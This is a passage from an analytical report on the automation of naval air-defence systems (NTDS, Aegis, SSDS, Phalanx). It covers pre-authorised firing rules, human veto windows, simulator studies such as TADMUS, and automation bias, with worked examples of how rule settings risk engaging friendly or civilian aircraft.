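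Automatic trackers have to show threatening tracks quickly while controlling the number of false ones. In the later US self-defence system described in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (2001), the software estimates how much clutter surrounds the ship and adjusts how long a run of detections it needs before showing a track.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each false echo has a one-in-ten chance of being followed on the next sweep by another that fits the same track. In open sea, with 10 false echoes per sweep, two further sweeps cut the expected number of false tracks to 0.1. Near land, with 1,000 false echoes per sweep, reaching 0.1 takes four. If the radar turns once every four seconds, the crew near land sees a real missile 8 seconds later than the crew in open sea. An electronically steered radar can reduce this delay by rechecking a suspicious echo immediately.

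By 1980, Boslaugh writes, most of the target data in the newer NTDS ships came in automatically. The crew could still see the raw radar picture, but they used it mainly to check the automatic system and step in if it seemed to be failing. Earlier operators who marked an aircraft by hand on every sweep had watched it continuously. An operator supervising a hundred automatic tracks might not look closely at an aircraft until the system ranked it as a threat.

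### Aegis

Aegis combines a radar, computers and missiles in one system that searches for targets, tracks them and guides missiles to them. The US Navy had earlier developed a radar for a similar system, Typhon, and planned a class of frigates to carry it. The radar was supposed to track many targets with electronically steered beams. When the Navy tested a smaller version aboard the trials ship Norton Sound between 1964 and 1966, operators could not detect a small jet even at the radar's minimum range.

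The sinking of the Israeli destroyer Eilat by Egyptian anti-ship missiles in October 1967 made the replacement project more urgent. Wayne Meyer, who took charge of Aegis in 1970, judged every proposed change by its calculated effect on five measures: reaction time, firepower, resistance to jamming and the environment, availability, and the area the ship could defend. Boslaugh says each measure had a numerical value but does not give the one for reaction time.

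The NTDS and Aegis offices disagreed about how target data should reach the weapons. The NTDS office wanted every target to go through threat evaluation and weapon assignment. The Aegis office wanted to send data on fast, low targets straight to the fire control computer, because those targets might hit the ship seconds after detection. The NTDS office replied that the evaluation took only milliseconds. If that was right, skipping the calculation would have saved almost no time, and only removing a human check could have saved whole seconds. The Navy ended the dispute by absorbing the NTDS functions into Aegis. Boslaugh mentions no test of the two routes.

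According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, the first development model of the radar was installed on the ship Norton Sound in 1973. During tests in 1975, the ship shot down eleven targets in a row, including drones, converted jet fighters and trainers, and two kinds of anti-aircraft missile. If the shots were independent and equally difficult, the true success rate was at least about 76 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That estimate is too high if the run was picked out because it was a good one. The Navy had sent up all the targets for the ship to destroy, so these shots did not test whether a crew would recognise an airliner.

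Aegis entered service in January 1983 aboard the cruiser Ticonderoga. The Navy says the system's radar can handle more than 100 targets. NAVSEA, which buys the Navy's ships and combat systems, says that Aegis's automation "minimizes operator dependency" and makes almost instantaneous decisions to engage possible. This claim comes from the system's owner, which gives no time in seconds or test result to support it. NAVSEA also treats less reliance on operators as a benefit, which is reasonable for calculating an intercept but less clearly so for identification. Under some settings, Aegis can also fire according to pre-authorised rules.

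### Upgrades, self-defence and shared sensors

While Aegis went into new ships, the Navy's older NTDS ships were running out of computing power. A Navy study in 1980 found that the computers, which had processed 15 functions in 1962, were processing 27. Symbols blinked or lagged behind their targets, and the computers took longer to answer requests for data. On some ships this began at half the number of tracks the system was designed to handle, so a system's design capacity can exceed what its crew can use.

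The Navy replaced NTDS in many of these ships with the Advanced Combat Direction System. Its new standard computer had 46 times the speed and 312 times the memory of the original. A wider upgrade added improved missiles, improved radars, and SYS-2, which combined data from the ship's sensors into one set of tracks. Boslaugh reports, without giving scores, that the upgraded ships sometimes did better than older Aegis ships in missile firings but could not match Aegis against a mass missile attack.

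Ship self-defence systems, which the US Navy developed for ships without Aegis, are for attacks that leave the least time to respond. They link a ship's sensors to its short-range missiles, guns and decoys, and can automate the sequence from detection to engagement. This sequence takes less than a minute, according to the Navy's training text.

The Navy also began to let a ship fire at targets it was not tracking itself. In 1988 the cruiser Biddle kept its radars silent while the Aegis cruiser Valley Forge tracked a target drone and sent Biddle the track over a data link. Biddle destroyed the drone at more than 100 miles. A later system, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, shares measurements precise enough for a ship to aim and fire without turning on its own search or fire control radar.

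Sensor sharing can gain more time than faster processing. In the earlier worked example, a ship first saw a low-flying missile at 27.7 km. If another ship or an aircraft reported it at 60 km, the crew would gain 111 s against the subsonic missile and 40 s against the supersonic one, minus any delay in sending the track. Even a ship with a 60-second reaction time would have about 8 s to judge the supersonic missile, instead of none. But the captain who fires would then depend on a track, and perhaps an identification, from another crew. If the identification was wrong, that crew would share the causal responsibility.

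### Machine-learned aids

The systems described so far follow rules that people wrote. A machine-learned aid is instead trained on examples to turn sensor data into warnings or recommendations. The Royal Navy tried two such aids in May 2021, during the missile-defence exercise Formidable Shield off Scotland. One, Startle, monitored the air picture and alerted operators to possible threats. The other, Sycoiea, helped identify incoming missiles and recommended a weapon for each.

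The Royal Navy said that Sycoiea could do this faster than the most experienced operator. Its announcement quoted a sailor who had spotted missile threats sooner than usual, but gave no times, error rates or number of trials. An exercise in which everyone expects missiles is also a poor test of how often the software would raise a false alarm over an airliner or a friendly fighter.

Engineers can use learned software for alerts and recommendations while keeping weapon control deterministic, meaning that fixed, written rules always turn the same inputs into the same command. This makes it easier to establish after a bad shot which condition permitted the launch. Fixed rules can still produce a bad shot, because they apply in the same way when a target has been mislabeled. Faults in written rules can also be hard to find, as the programmers who hunted for Oriskany's clock error discovered.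 They could trace that failure to one instruction, but a learned classifier's mistake may not come from any single line of code.

### How far the figures can be compared

The table compares the main systems. "Not published" means public accounts of a system's trials and design give no figure in seconds.

| System | Detects and tracks | Identifies | Assigns weapons | Fires | Tracks handled | Reaction time |
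|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand plotting, 1948 | People | People | People | People | About 12 raids | Not published |
| Analogue weapon direction, 1950s | People mark targets; machine predicts paths | People | People | A person | Usually 8 | Not published |
| Comprehensive Display System, 1957 | People mark and update; machine stores | People | People | People, on separate equipment | 96 | Not published |
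| NTDS trial, 1961–62 | People mark; machine calculates motion | People | Machine recommends | A person, on separate equipment | Attacks by up to 20 groups | Not published |
| NTDS with the firing key, 1966 | As above | People | Machine recommends | A person at an NTDS console | Not published | Saving of "a few seconds", not measured |
| Advanced Combat Direction System with SYS-2, 1980s | Machine; people supervise | People with machine help | Machine recommends | A person | Not published | Not published |
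| Aegis, from 1983 | Machine; people supervise | People with machine help | Machine recommends, or follows preset rules | A person, or machine under preset rules | More than 100 | Not published |
| Ship Self-Defense System, 1990s onward | Machine; people supervise | People with machine help | Machine recommends, or follows preset rules | A person, or machine under preset rules | Not published | Under a minute from detection to engagement |
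| Royal Navy learned aids, 2021 | Existing ship systems | Machine advises | Machine recommends | People | Not published | Not published |

The clearest change is that machines took over more of the work, first the calculation of motion, then recommendations, then detection, while people kept much of the responsibility for identification. The track counts, which range from 12 to more than 100, measure different things. The British figure for 1948 is the number of raids that crews could both plot and engage. The 96 tracks of the Comprehensive Display System are spaces in its memory, which the ship could fill only with enough operators, and the figure for Aegis is the official capacity of its radar.

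The threats also changed. Crews in 1948 faced jets at many heights, some of which they could see a long way off, while later designers worried about missiles that appeared only seconds before impact. A system that reacted in half the time could still leave its crew with less time to decide. The trials also differed, with NTDS facing piloted aircraft in mock attacks and Aegis firing real missiles at drones. None of the published scores measures how often a crew would have shot at a friendly or civilian aircraft.

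The only reaction time in the table, the minute given in the training text, runs from detection to engagement, so it includes any time the crew spends deciding, which the decision-time formula counts separately. Navies have good reason to keep the more useful figures secret, since an attacker who knew a ship's reaction time could work out how close a missile must be when it appears for the ship to respond too late. Outsiders can therefore establish that machines took over many of the slowest tasks, but not how many seconds each new system gave a crew for judgment.

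## Firing rules set before the attack

A crew can also make part of the firing decision before any target appears. The captain sets a pre-authorised firing rule, which the US Navy calls a doctrine statement, specifying the conditions under which the combat direction system may propose an engagement or carry one out. During an attack, the system only has to compare each track with those conditions, which takes a fraction of a second.

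### Early naval thinking

A student at the US Naval War College wrote the thesis *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea* (1961) while the NTDS project officers were promising captains that their computer would never fire. The thesis would let computers make only decisions that recur in the same form or that people can foresee months ahead. People must also be able to reduce the decision to clear rules, listing every course of action and putting a value on every outcome. Its examples include assigning weapons to targets, identifying aircraft and, in defence against ballistic missiles, deciding to fire.

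The student did not expect a computer to decide better than an officer who had time to think, because it could only follow a program that people had written. It might do better than an officer who was rushed or distracted. The student wanted people to be able to override it, but only within a time limit, so that hesitation did not use up the seconds the computer saved. A commander who relied on the program would have to understand and approve its criteria. To that extent he would answer for the programmer's work, as he already did for officers acting under his authority.

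The student admitted that the armed forces had no agreed scale for valuing outcomes. In the thesis's example about where to place a carrier in a formation, the only score is the carrier's chance of survival. By that measure, a ship with missiles to spare should fire at every approaching aircraft it cannot identify, because the score does not include the lives of the people aboard the aircraft.

### The fields of a rule

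Navies keep the settings of their real rules secret, so the rule in this table is invented. It requires the system to engage any unidentified track within 25 km that is flying faster than 200 m/s.

| Field | Setting | What a different setting would do |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Within 25 km | A shorter range gives the crew longer to step in but allows fewer shots |
| Speed | Above 200 m/s | A higher limit spares more aircraft but lets slower missiles through |
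| Height | Any | A ceiling spares airliners at cruising height, but also missiles that dive from above |
| Bearing | Any | Leaving out a sector protects friendly aircraft returning that way, but an attacker may use it too |
| Identity | Unidentified | Requiring the label "hostile" means that a person or program must first find evidence for it |
| Weapon | Medium-range missile | A close-in gun endangers fewer aircraft but gives up the early shots |

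A track has to meet every condition at once, so each added condition spares some harmless aircraft but may spare some attackers. The drafter can write a second rule that forbids firing in certain areas, such as an air lane.

### From draft to active rule

Some of the logic is built into the ship's software. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported for fiscal 2022 that a new version of the Ship Self-Defense System would include major changes to engagement doctrine. The ship's officers then adapt the general rules to their own equipment and mission. The Navy's specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, calls for a volume to help them do this. It also describes how the crew enters doctrine by hand to select and adjust the system's automatic reactions.

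*Battle Orders*, a set of US Navy training slides republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), advises captains to write down how much freedom the tactical action officer, who fights the ship on the captain's behalf, has to release weapons. These orders can also include engagement criteria and pre-planned responses. *Fighting Notebook*, another set of Navy slides republished by FAS, recommends adding a summary of the rules of engagement and timelines for each threat, which would help an officer choose the range in a firing rule.

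The crew must do more than enter a rule to make the ship ready to fire. FAS's *Weapon Posture 1* describes a state of readiness in which the crew has installed the firing devices and may have set the system to track and engage automatically. Even then, operators must take further steps before any weapon can fire, so the system can engage automatically only after people have completed all these steps.

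The crew must also be able to reverse these rules. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions. Deactivating one rule leaves any others active, while taking the weapons out of automatic mode prevents all of them from firing unless a person orders it.

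### Aegis from manual to automatic

*Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992), a master's report, described the version of Aegis then entering service. Its Command and Decision computers held both the firing rules and the ship's main file of tracks. The captain could order an engagement from his console, and the weapon control computers would then calculate when to launch and schedule the radar to illuminate the target for the missile. His display and the firing rules used the same track file, so a wrong label in it would affect both his decisions and the rules' output.

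In manual operation, a person chooses the target and orders the shot. In semi-automatic operation, the system proposes an engagement and a person approves it. In automatic operation, the system fires under an active rule instead of a person's order. The US Navy calls one such setting Auto-Special.

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person chooses the target before activating it, and as autonomous if the weapon selects the target after a person activates it. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, classes the automatic mode of Aegis as autonomous. He writes that such modes are for raids too large for human operators to handle, and that Aegis can quickly return to human control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

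The Navy's manual specification also distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation when it discusses matching threats to weapons, so "automatic" does not always refer to firing. A ship can match threats to weapons automatically but still wait for a person to fire. In NAVSEA's public account of Aegis, operators choose the weapon while computers calculate the timing and the interception point.

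Weapons for slower kinds of attack required more human action aboard the same ships. An officer had to turn a key to fire a Harpoon anti-ship missile, and the captain had to sign a paper plan before the crew launched an anti-ship Tomahawk. Young listed operator approval of every engagement as a requirement for future ships. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out the automatic mode that Aegis already had.

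### Close-in guns and short-range missiles

Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own search and tracking radars, so it can find and shoot at a target without data from the rest of the ship. It selects targets mainly by their motion and has no IFF interrogator of its own. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a Navy training text, the Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) directs both Phalanx and short-range missiles. It either displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires weapons, jams the attacker or launches decoys. Launching a decoy by mistake does far less harm than firing a missile by mistake, so a captain could reasonably allow automatic decoy launches under looser conditions than automatic missile fire.

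The table shows who has to act in each setting. The exact buttons and sequences differ between ships and software versions.

| Setting | For a shot to happen | To stop it before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, manual | A person selects the track and orders the engagement | No action needed |
| Aegis, semi-automatic | A person approves the system's proposal | No action needed |
| Aegis, automatic | No further action once people have activated a rule and readied the weapons | A person deactivates the rule, corrects the track's label or orders "hold fire" |
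| SSDS, recommending | An operator acts on the recommendation | No action needed |
| SSDS, automatic | No further action once people have set the mode and readied the weapons | A person leaves automatic mode or orders "hold fire" |
| Phalanx, manual | An operator fires once the gun is tracking a target | No action needed |
| Phalanx, automatic | No further action once people have armed the gun and set the mode | A person orders the gun to hold fire |

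Whether the crew can stop a shot after firing depends on the weapon. The Sea Sparrow missile homes in on the ship's radar signal reflected off the target, so switching off that radar should make it miss. The Rolling Airframe Missile steers itself after launch, and the crew cannot recall a gun round.

An automatic weapon also has to avoid firing at false tracks. The engineers who described SSDS in *SSDS MK 2 COMBAT SYSTEM INTEGRATION* wanted "many, many years" between false engagements. The tracking software gives each new track a score:

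score = log₁₀(1/expected false tracks per hour)

SSDS fires automatically only when a track's score is high enough, and otherwise waits for more detections to raise it. A score of 5 corresponds to one false track in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If 30 ships ran continuously in automatic mode at that rate, one of them would fire at nothing about every four and a half months. This check establishes only that an object is there. It does not protect an airliner, because a large aircraft flying straight will usually pass easily.

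### One rule and three targets

Consider how the invented rule would treat a missile, a friendly jet and an airliner.

The subsonic missile from the earlier calculations crosses the horizon at 27.7 km and comes within 25 km about 9 s later. It gives no IFF reply and flies at 290 m/s, so a ship with a 10-second reaction time can fire almost as soon as the missile meets the conditions. The rule could fail if the attacker used a slower missile than the drafter expected. The missile in Smith's demonstration case flies at 700 km/h (194 m/s), just below the limit. The rule could also fail if the system attached the missile's echoes to a friendly aircraft's track and so labelled the missile friendly.

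The friendly jet is returning to a carrier near the ship at 240 m/s. Normally its IFF replies and its position on the data link identify it as a friend, and the system does not fire on it. But if its transponder fails and the ship cannot match its link report to the radar track, the jet becomes unidentified and meets every condition for firing, because the drafter mistakenly let missing evidence count as a reason to fire.

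One fault can also affect many aircraft. Suppose 12 jets are returning and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing to reply. On average, 0.6 of them will not reply. If the ship's interrogator fails, none of the 12 will reply, and only the data link can protect them. An officer who saw all 12 jets lose their labels together might suspect the equipment. The invented rule checks each track separately, so it cannot detect that pattern.

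The airliner is cruising at 230 m/s. It answers civil interrogations, but whether the drafter and the operators accept a civil reply as identification is up to them. If they require stronger evidence, such as a match with a published flight plan, a delayed or diverted flight could remain unidentified. Whether the rule allowed firing on it would then depend on the speed condition. The table gives the chance that a single speed estimate exceeds the limit for each of the two velocity errors used earlier, assuming normally distributed errors.

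| Speed limit | Velocity error | Airliner at 230 m/s exceeds it | Missile at 290 m/s exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 35 m/s | 80% | 99.5% |
| 200 m/s | 9 m/s | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 260 m/s | 35 m/s | 20% | 80% |
| 260 m/s | 9 m/s | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

A more precise track makes the wrongful shot almost certain if the limit is 200 m/s, but nearly eliminates it if the limit is 260 m/s. Better tracking makes the system apply the drafter's choice of limit more consistently, whether that choice was good or bad. Even the better limit depends on the wind, because the radar measures speed over the sea. A tailwind of 30 m/s, common at cruising height, would bring the airliner to 260 m/s, and its measured speed would then have a one in two chance of exceeding the limit.

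### What happens to decision time

Officers may have hours or days to draft a rule. They can consult lawyers and intelligence staff, argue about the speed limit and test the rule on a day of recorded traffic with the weapons disconnected. This allows far better deliberation than a 20-second discussion with a missile on the way. But when they draft the rule, they cannot know whether the interrogator will be working, which flight will leave late or which jet will come back with a damaged radio. The officer on watch may know these things, but under an automatic rule that knowledge affects the decision to fire only if the officer intervenes.

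The range set in the rule determines how long the officer has to do so. With a range of 25 km, the 10-second system fires at the subsonic missile about 10 s after detecting it. With a range of 15.8 km, it fires after 41 s, and the ship still has three shots. The crew could use the extra 31 s to judge the track themselves, and the system would fire only if they had not acted by then. Against the supersonic missile, however, the system fires after only 15 s under the 15.8 km rule. A drafter who wanted a similar pause for both missiles would have to write the condition in seconds to impact instead of kilometres.

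The risk of a wrongful engagement also depends on how long the rule stays active. Suppose 40 airliners a day pass within its range and the crew fails to identify one in every 200. If the rule engages every unidentified airliner, a ship that leaves it on all day can expect a wrongful engagement every five days. If the crew activates it for only half an hour during an attack, the chance falls to about 1 in 240, assuming that traffic is steady and operators make no more mistakes than usual. Both assumptions are optimistic during an attack, but a short activation still keeps most airliners from being exposed to the rule.

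Someone writing firing rules in advance needs to know less about the later encounter when few harmless objects can meet the conditions for firing. Work gives the example of CAPTOR, a US deep-water mine that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, no civilian traffic travelled at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were, but none of these protections exist in the airspace over a busy strait.

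Fighter crews have often fired from a shorter range so that they could identify their targets better. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) reports that identification problems, combined with the rules of engagement, kept air-to-air shots well inside the missiles' maximum range. The Council proposed combining data from many sensors with airline flight plans so that crews could identify aircraft from farther away. The same data would improve a ship's firing rules, because fewer harmless aircraft would remain unidentified when they came within range.

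### The veto window

Defenders of automatic modes often point out that a person can still stop the shot. This preserves control only if the person notices that the system is about to fire, understands why the shot may be wrong, and acts. If these steps take 3, 10 and 2 seconds, the person needs 15 seconds to stop the shot.

The time available to correct a wrong label starts when the label goes wrong, which may be long after the ship detects the jet. A friendly jet first seen at 80 km takes almost four minutes to come within the 25 km range of the invented rule. If it has been unidentified all along, an officer has plenty of time to question the label. But if it loses its friendly label at 30 km, the officer has only 21 s, which is enough to check one jet but not two.

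Officers also differ in how fast they decide. Suppose the system displays each planned shot for 15 s before firing, and the officer needs 5 s to notice it and act, which leaves 10 s to think. With the decision times in Calfee and Rowe's simulation, the balanced officer would decide within 10 s half the time and the cautious one only a third of the time. The cautious officer, who is more inclined to look for further evidence, would therefore be less likely to stop a wrongful shot.

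A longer window would help, but the ship may not have time for one. Against the supersonic missile, a 10-second reaction time followed by a 15-second window leaves only about 2 s before the missile reaches the last firing range. The 1961 thesis recommended a time limit on human intervention for this reason. Close-in guns leave even less time. If a gun opens fire at 2 km, the subsonic missile is about 7 s from the ship and the supersonic one 2.5 s. A person cannot usefully review each shot at that range, so the main human decision is whether to put the gun in automatic mode.

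An officer who suspects a general fault can take every weapon out of automatic mode at once. This is much quicker than checking 12 jets, but the crew would then have to deal with any real missiles by hand. Designers can also make errors easier to notice. After testing an early version of SSDS, the Navy planned a software change that would require operators to acknowledge discrepancies in a target's identification.

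Navies do not publish how long a planned shot stays on the display, how often crews use automatic modes or how often anyone has vetoed a shot. A navy could test the veto by simulating a transponder failure on a friendly aircraft during an exercise and timing the crew's response. The crew should not know in advance, because a crew that expected the failure would notice it much sooner than one in combat. Filipoff warns in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that scripted training can hide a decline in technical competence.

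## Experiments with officers and operators

The closest published tests of how crews behave under time pressure took place in simulators. The US Navy began one series, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its researchers first recorded the mistakes experienced officers made with existing displays, then tested whether a different display reduced them.

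### Experienced officers near the shore

The TADMUS laboratory had six linked computers that imitated consoles in an Aegis cruiser's combat information center. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) described pilot sessions there in which ten teams each worked through three scenarios. The scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf, where friendly, neutral and hostile countries were close together and had similar modern weapons, and several friendly states had reasons to change allegiance. In each scenario, one or more contacts of uncertain origin approached and did not respond to warnings.

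Many real encounters of this kind end when the aircraft flies away, so the researchers ended their scenarios the same way. This was realistic, but nobody could then score a decision by its outcome. Observers instead judged how the team reached it, for example whether the officers used the available information and gave the required warnings.

The observers recorded 148 errors. The most common was losing the overall tactical picture, which happened 33 times, 18 of them in a single scenario. Teams failed 21 times to act on a colleague's report. They gave standard warnings too late ten times and too early twice. In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant a hostile one, a mistake that in a firing order would send a missile at the wrong aircraft.

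*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports the main baseline experiment. Six pairs of serving officers, one acting as captain and the other as tactical action officer, went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes each. Each scenario had 11 to 14 contacts of interest among many others. Other naval personnel played the four supporting roles, because support teams in the pilot sessions had varied widely in skill. The researchers transcribed every conversation and counted errors that could cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment. Three naval experts agreed closely on which cases had the most errors.

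The pairs made 14 such errors on average, with a range from 9 to 22 and a standard deviation of 3.7, and carried out only about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. The average appears to be for one pair in one scenario, or one error roughly every 107 seconds. If it covered all four scenarios, the six pairs would have made only 84 errors in total. The total must have been higher, because two wrongful engagements made up 3 per cent of one class of error, which puts that class at about 57 to 80 errors, and Hutchins and colleagues write that most errors belonged to other classes.

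Most of the errors were failures to act. Officers let aircraft come within weapon range without taking defensive measures, or left out steps such as warnings. Both wrongful engagements involved Mirage F-1 fighters. In one, officers had not established the aircraft's identity, and in the other they had not warned it or illuminated it with radar. Hutchins and colleagues counted the missing steps as the error and did not claim that the aircraft were improper targets.

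Some of the errors reflected a conflict between the officers' duties. Improper warnings made up 29 per cent of the errors that the researchers attributed to lost awareness. Most of these warnings went to aircraft still inside their own country's airspace or were at the wrong level of urgency. Johnston, Paris and Smith point out in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that an aircraft near the coast may have the ship within range before it leaves that airspace. An officer who waits to warn it, as the rules require, may then have to defend the ship almost immediately. Faster computing would not resolve that conflict, though an earlier reminder might help the officer plan for it.

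The existing displays also made officers rely heavily on memory. To notice that an aircraft had descended from 14,000 to 10,000 feet, an officer had to remember the first altitude and subtract the second. Officers sometimes cycled through three or four contacts in a minute. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the resulting mistakes. Officers confused climbing aircraft with descending ones, forgot track numbers and linked their own earlier actions to the wrong aircraft. They also kept their first assessment of a threat throughout the scenario despite new information.

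An earlier analysis of 14 real incidents, which Hutchins and colleagues cite, helps explain why first impressions lasted. In about 87 per cent of their assessments, Aegis officers recognised a situation by its resemblance to a familiar one. They compared several courses of action in only 5 per cent of cases. Relying on recognition is fast and often works well, but if an early label makes an airliner look like a familiar threat, the officer may quickly choose the response for that threat.

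### A display that shows a track's history

The TADMUS researchers then designed a second display to use alongside the existing ones. One panel plotted a contact's height and range over time, with the weapon ranges of both the contact and the ship. Another showed planned responses on a timeline. A third listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of the contact, along with the assumptions behind it. The designers wanted to support the officers' judgment rather than automate it, so they kept filtering and processing to a minimum.

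Eight expert teams tested an early version of the new display. Each team went through two crowded peacekeeping scenarios with it and two without it, in a varied order, for a total of 32 runs. At set times, the researchers asked the captain and tactical action officer to name the most important contacts, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts.

With the new display, the officers named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. The display made little difference late in the scenario, probably because the threats were obvious by then. The officers were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time. They did not warn or illuminate more aircraft, but some of the experts thought this was a poor measure of performance because these actions can provoke a pilot who means no harm.

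Morrison and colleagues show the sizes of these gains in bar charts and report that they were significant at the 5 per cent level. They give a fuller statistic for conversation, reporting that the teams exchanged less basic sensor information by voice when they had the display (t = 2.16, 15 degrees of freedom). That corresponds to an average reduction of 0.54 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from almost zero to about twice that. Fifteen degrees of freedom imply 16 comparisons, but there were eight teams, so each team seems to have been counted twice and the real uncertainty is probably greater.

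The result for defensive action has another weakness. The experts scored defensive action with a modified version of a team performance index, and Johnston and colleagues later said that getting raters to agree on that index was a major challenge. They rewrote the scoring sheet and retrained the raters for the programme's final experiment.

The officers were looking at the new display in 66 per cent of checks made once a minute. They mostly used the panels that gave a quick view of a contact and its planned responses. They rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but used it less. They also asked for a way to override the system's threat assessments and priorities. On the test display, they could ignore an assessment they disagreed with but could not correct it.

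For the final experiment, Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight six-person teams using the ordinary displays with eight that had both the new display and five and a half hours of training. This comparison could not separate the effect of the display from that of the training. Five more teams had used the display without the training, mainly to refine the procedure. The researchers also planned to track the tactical action officer's eyes to see what evidence he looked at in the minutes before a decision.

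### Sharing tracks between officer and machine

Dutch researchers went further and let the machine do some of the officer's work. The officer and the machine each label every track, and the system stores the two sets separately. As the level of automation rises from ADVICE to SYSTEM, the machine has more freedom to act on its own labels.

Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, describe how the crew limits these changes. Before an operation, the user sets a lower and an upper bound on what the machine may do, which they call working agreements. A captain might let the machine identify airliners in a published air lane but require a person to label any track hostile. The researchers wanted to stop the machine from taking over responsibility that nobody had meant to give it.

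Within those bounds, the machine can take on many tracks when the officer is overloaded and return them when the workload falls. It can also step in on a single track that the officer has missed, such as a hostile missile that nobody has engaged by the time it reaches a set distance. De Greef and Arciszewski estimate overload from the number and type of tracks, the officer's reaction time to alerts and the number of tracks on which the officer's and machine's assessments differ.

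Using disagreement as a sign of overload is risky, because the officer may be right. Suppose several friendly jets lose their transponders and the machine labels them suspect. An officer who has spoken to the pilots keeps them labelled friendly, so disagreements rise. If the system treats this as overload, it may hand more tracks to the machine just when its labels are least reliable. De Greef and Arciszewski recognise that some disagreement is inevitable and combine it with other signals, but a strict upper bound would be a more dependable safeguard.

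The researchers first tested whether the number and type of tracks predicted workload. Eighteen university students identified aircraft and ships in scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload from one to five every 100 seconds. Among the 17 with complete data, the scenario accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation in each student's average ratings. The researchers increased the number of tracks and the number of hostile ones together, so they could not separate the two effects.

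The more realistic trial involved four warfare officers and four warfare officer assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. After a day of instruction and practice, each worked alone at a simulated ship's console with four touch screens and a helicopter to direct. The 20-minute scenarios included conventional air and surface threats, and smuggling patrols with a possible terrorist attack. The officers performed clearly better when the machine could adapt, but their ratings of workload and trust did not change.

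*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports an overall efficiency gain of 60 per cent, rising to 65 per cent in the more complicated scenarios with irregular opponents. The time this would save depends on how efficiency is defined. If an officer needs 10 seconds per track, handling 60 per cent more tracks in the same time would reduce that to 6.25 seconds, while a 60 per cent cut in time would reduce it to 4 seconds.

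The evaluation found no negative side effects, but with only eight participants this is weak reassurance. Even if a side effect would have been obvious in anyone who had it, seeing none in eight people is consistent with a true rate of up to about 31 per cent. The unchanged workload is also hard to interpret, because the officers may have spent the time they gained examining difficult tracks or supervising the machine.

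### Speed, quality and doubt

*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, reviews an experiment in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and the operators made only higher-level decisions, such as changes of target. The table shows separately what each study found about speed, quality and whether people questioned the machine.

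| Study | Comparison | Speed | Quality | Questioning the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TADMUS display, eight teams | With and without the new display | Earlier recognition of critical contacts and more timely defence | Closer agreement with experts until late in the scenario | Less use of the evidence panel than of the quick-view panels |
| Dutch trial, eight naval personnel | With and without adaptive automation | Efficiency 60 per cent higher | No negative side effects found | Trust ratings unchanged |
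| Missile supervision, 13 or 14 results per condition | 8, 12 or 16 missiles | Operators fully occupied at 16 missiles | Performance and awareness significantly worse at 16 | Not a measured outcome |

The first two studies give reasonable evidence that a good aid helps officers notice and respond to threats sooner. In the TADMUS trial, the officers also made better choices about which contacts deserved attention. The trial could not score whether they were right to fire or hold fire, because its scenarios had no right or wrong ending.

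None of the three studies measured how long officers spent questioning a recommendation. The drop in conversation in the TADMUS trial may even have caused officers to miss useful information. Officers who can read a contact's speed on a screen save the time of asking a colleague, but that colleague might also have mentioned that the contact looked like an airliner.

Researchers could directly measure how officers question a machine's recommendation by recording how long they wait after receiving it and what they do in that time. Calling another ship or repeating an IFF interrogation would count as checking, but waiting without seeking new evidence would not. The length of the wait alone would not show whether an officer had checked.

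### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. Cummings and colleagues give the example of the Patriot, a land-based air-defence missile system that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003. In automatic mode, the operator had about 15 seconds to veto a launch, which Cummings and colleagues consider too little time to investigate false targets or check whether an aircraft was friendly. The US Army reported afterwards that soldiers relied on the system completely, and it had no standard for training them.

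Those incidents show that operators sometimes accept wrong advice, but not how often, because they are a few known failures with no comparison group. They also don't show whether the operators trusted the machine too much or had no time to check it. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving operators the same wrong recommendation and allowing some 15 seconds to respond and others a minute.

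Following an aid's advice can reduce total errors while causing some that a person would have avoided. In an invented example, an officer working alone labels 80 of every 100 tracks correctly, and an aid labels 95 correctly. By always following the aid, the officer cuts the number of errors from 20 to 5. But if the officer and the aid make mistakes independently, the officer alone would have labelled four of those five tracks correctly. Counting only total errors would therefore show a large benefit, while examining only the aid's mistakes would show serious automation bias.

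The balance changes if the aid becomes less accurate without the officer knowing. The next table adds a third way of working, in which the officer checks every recommendation, catches four out of five wrong ones and rejects one in 20 correct ones.

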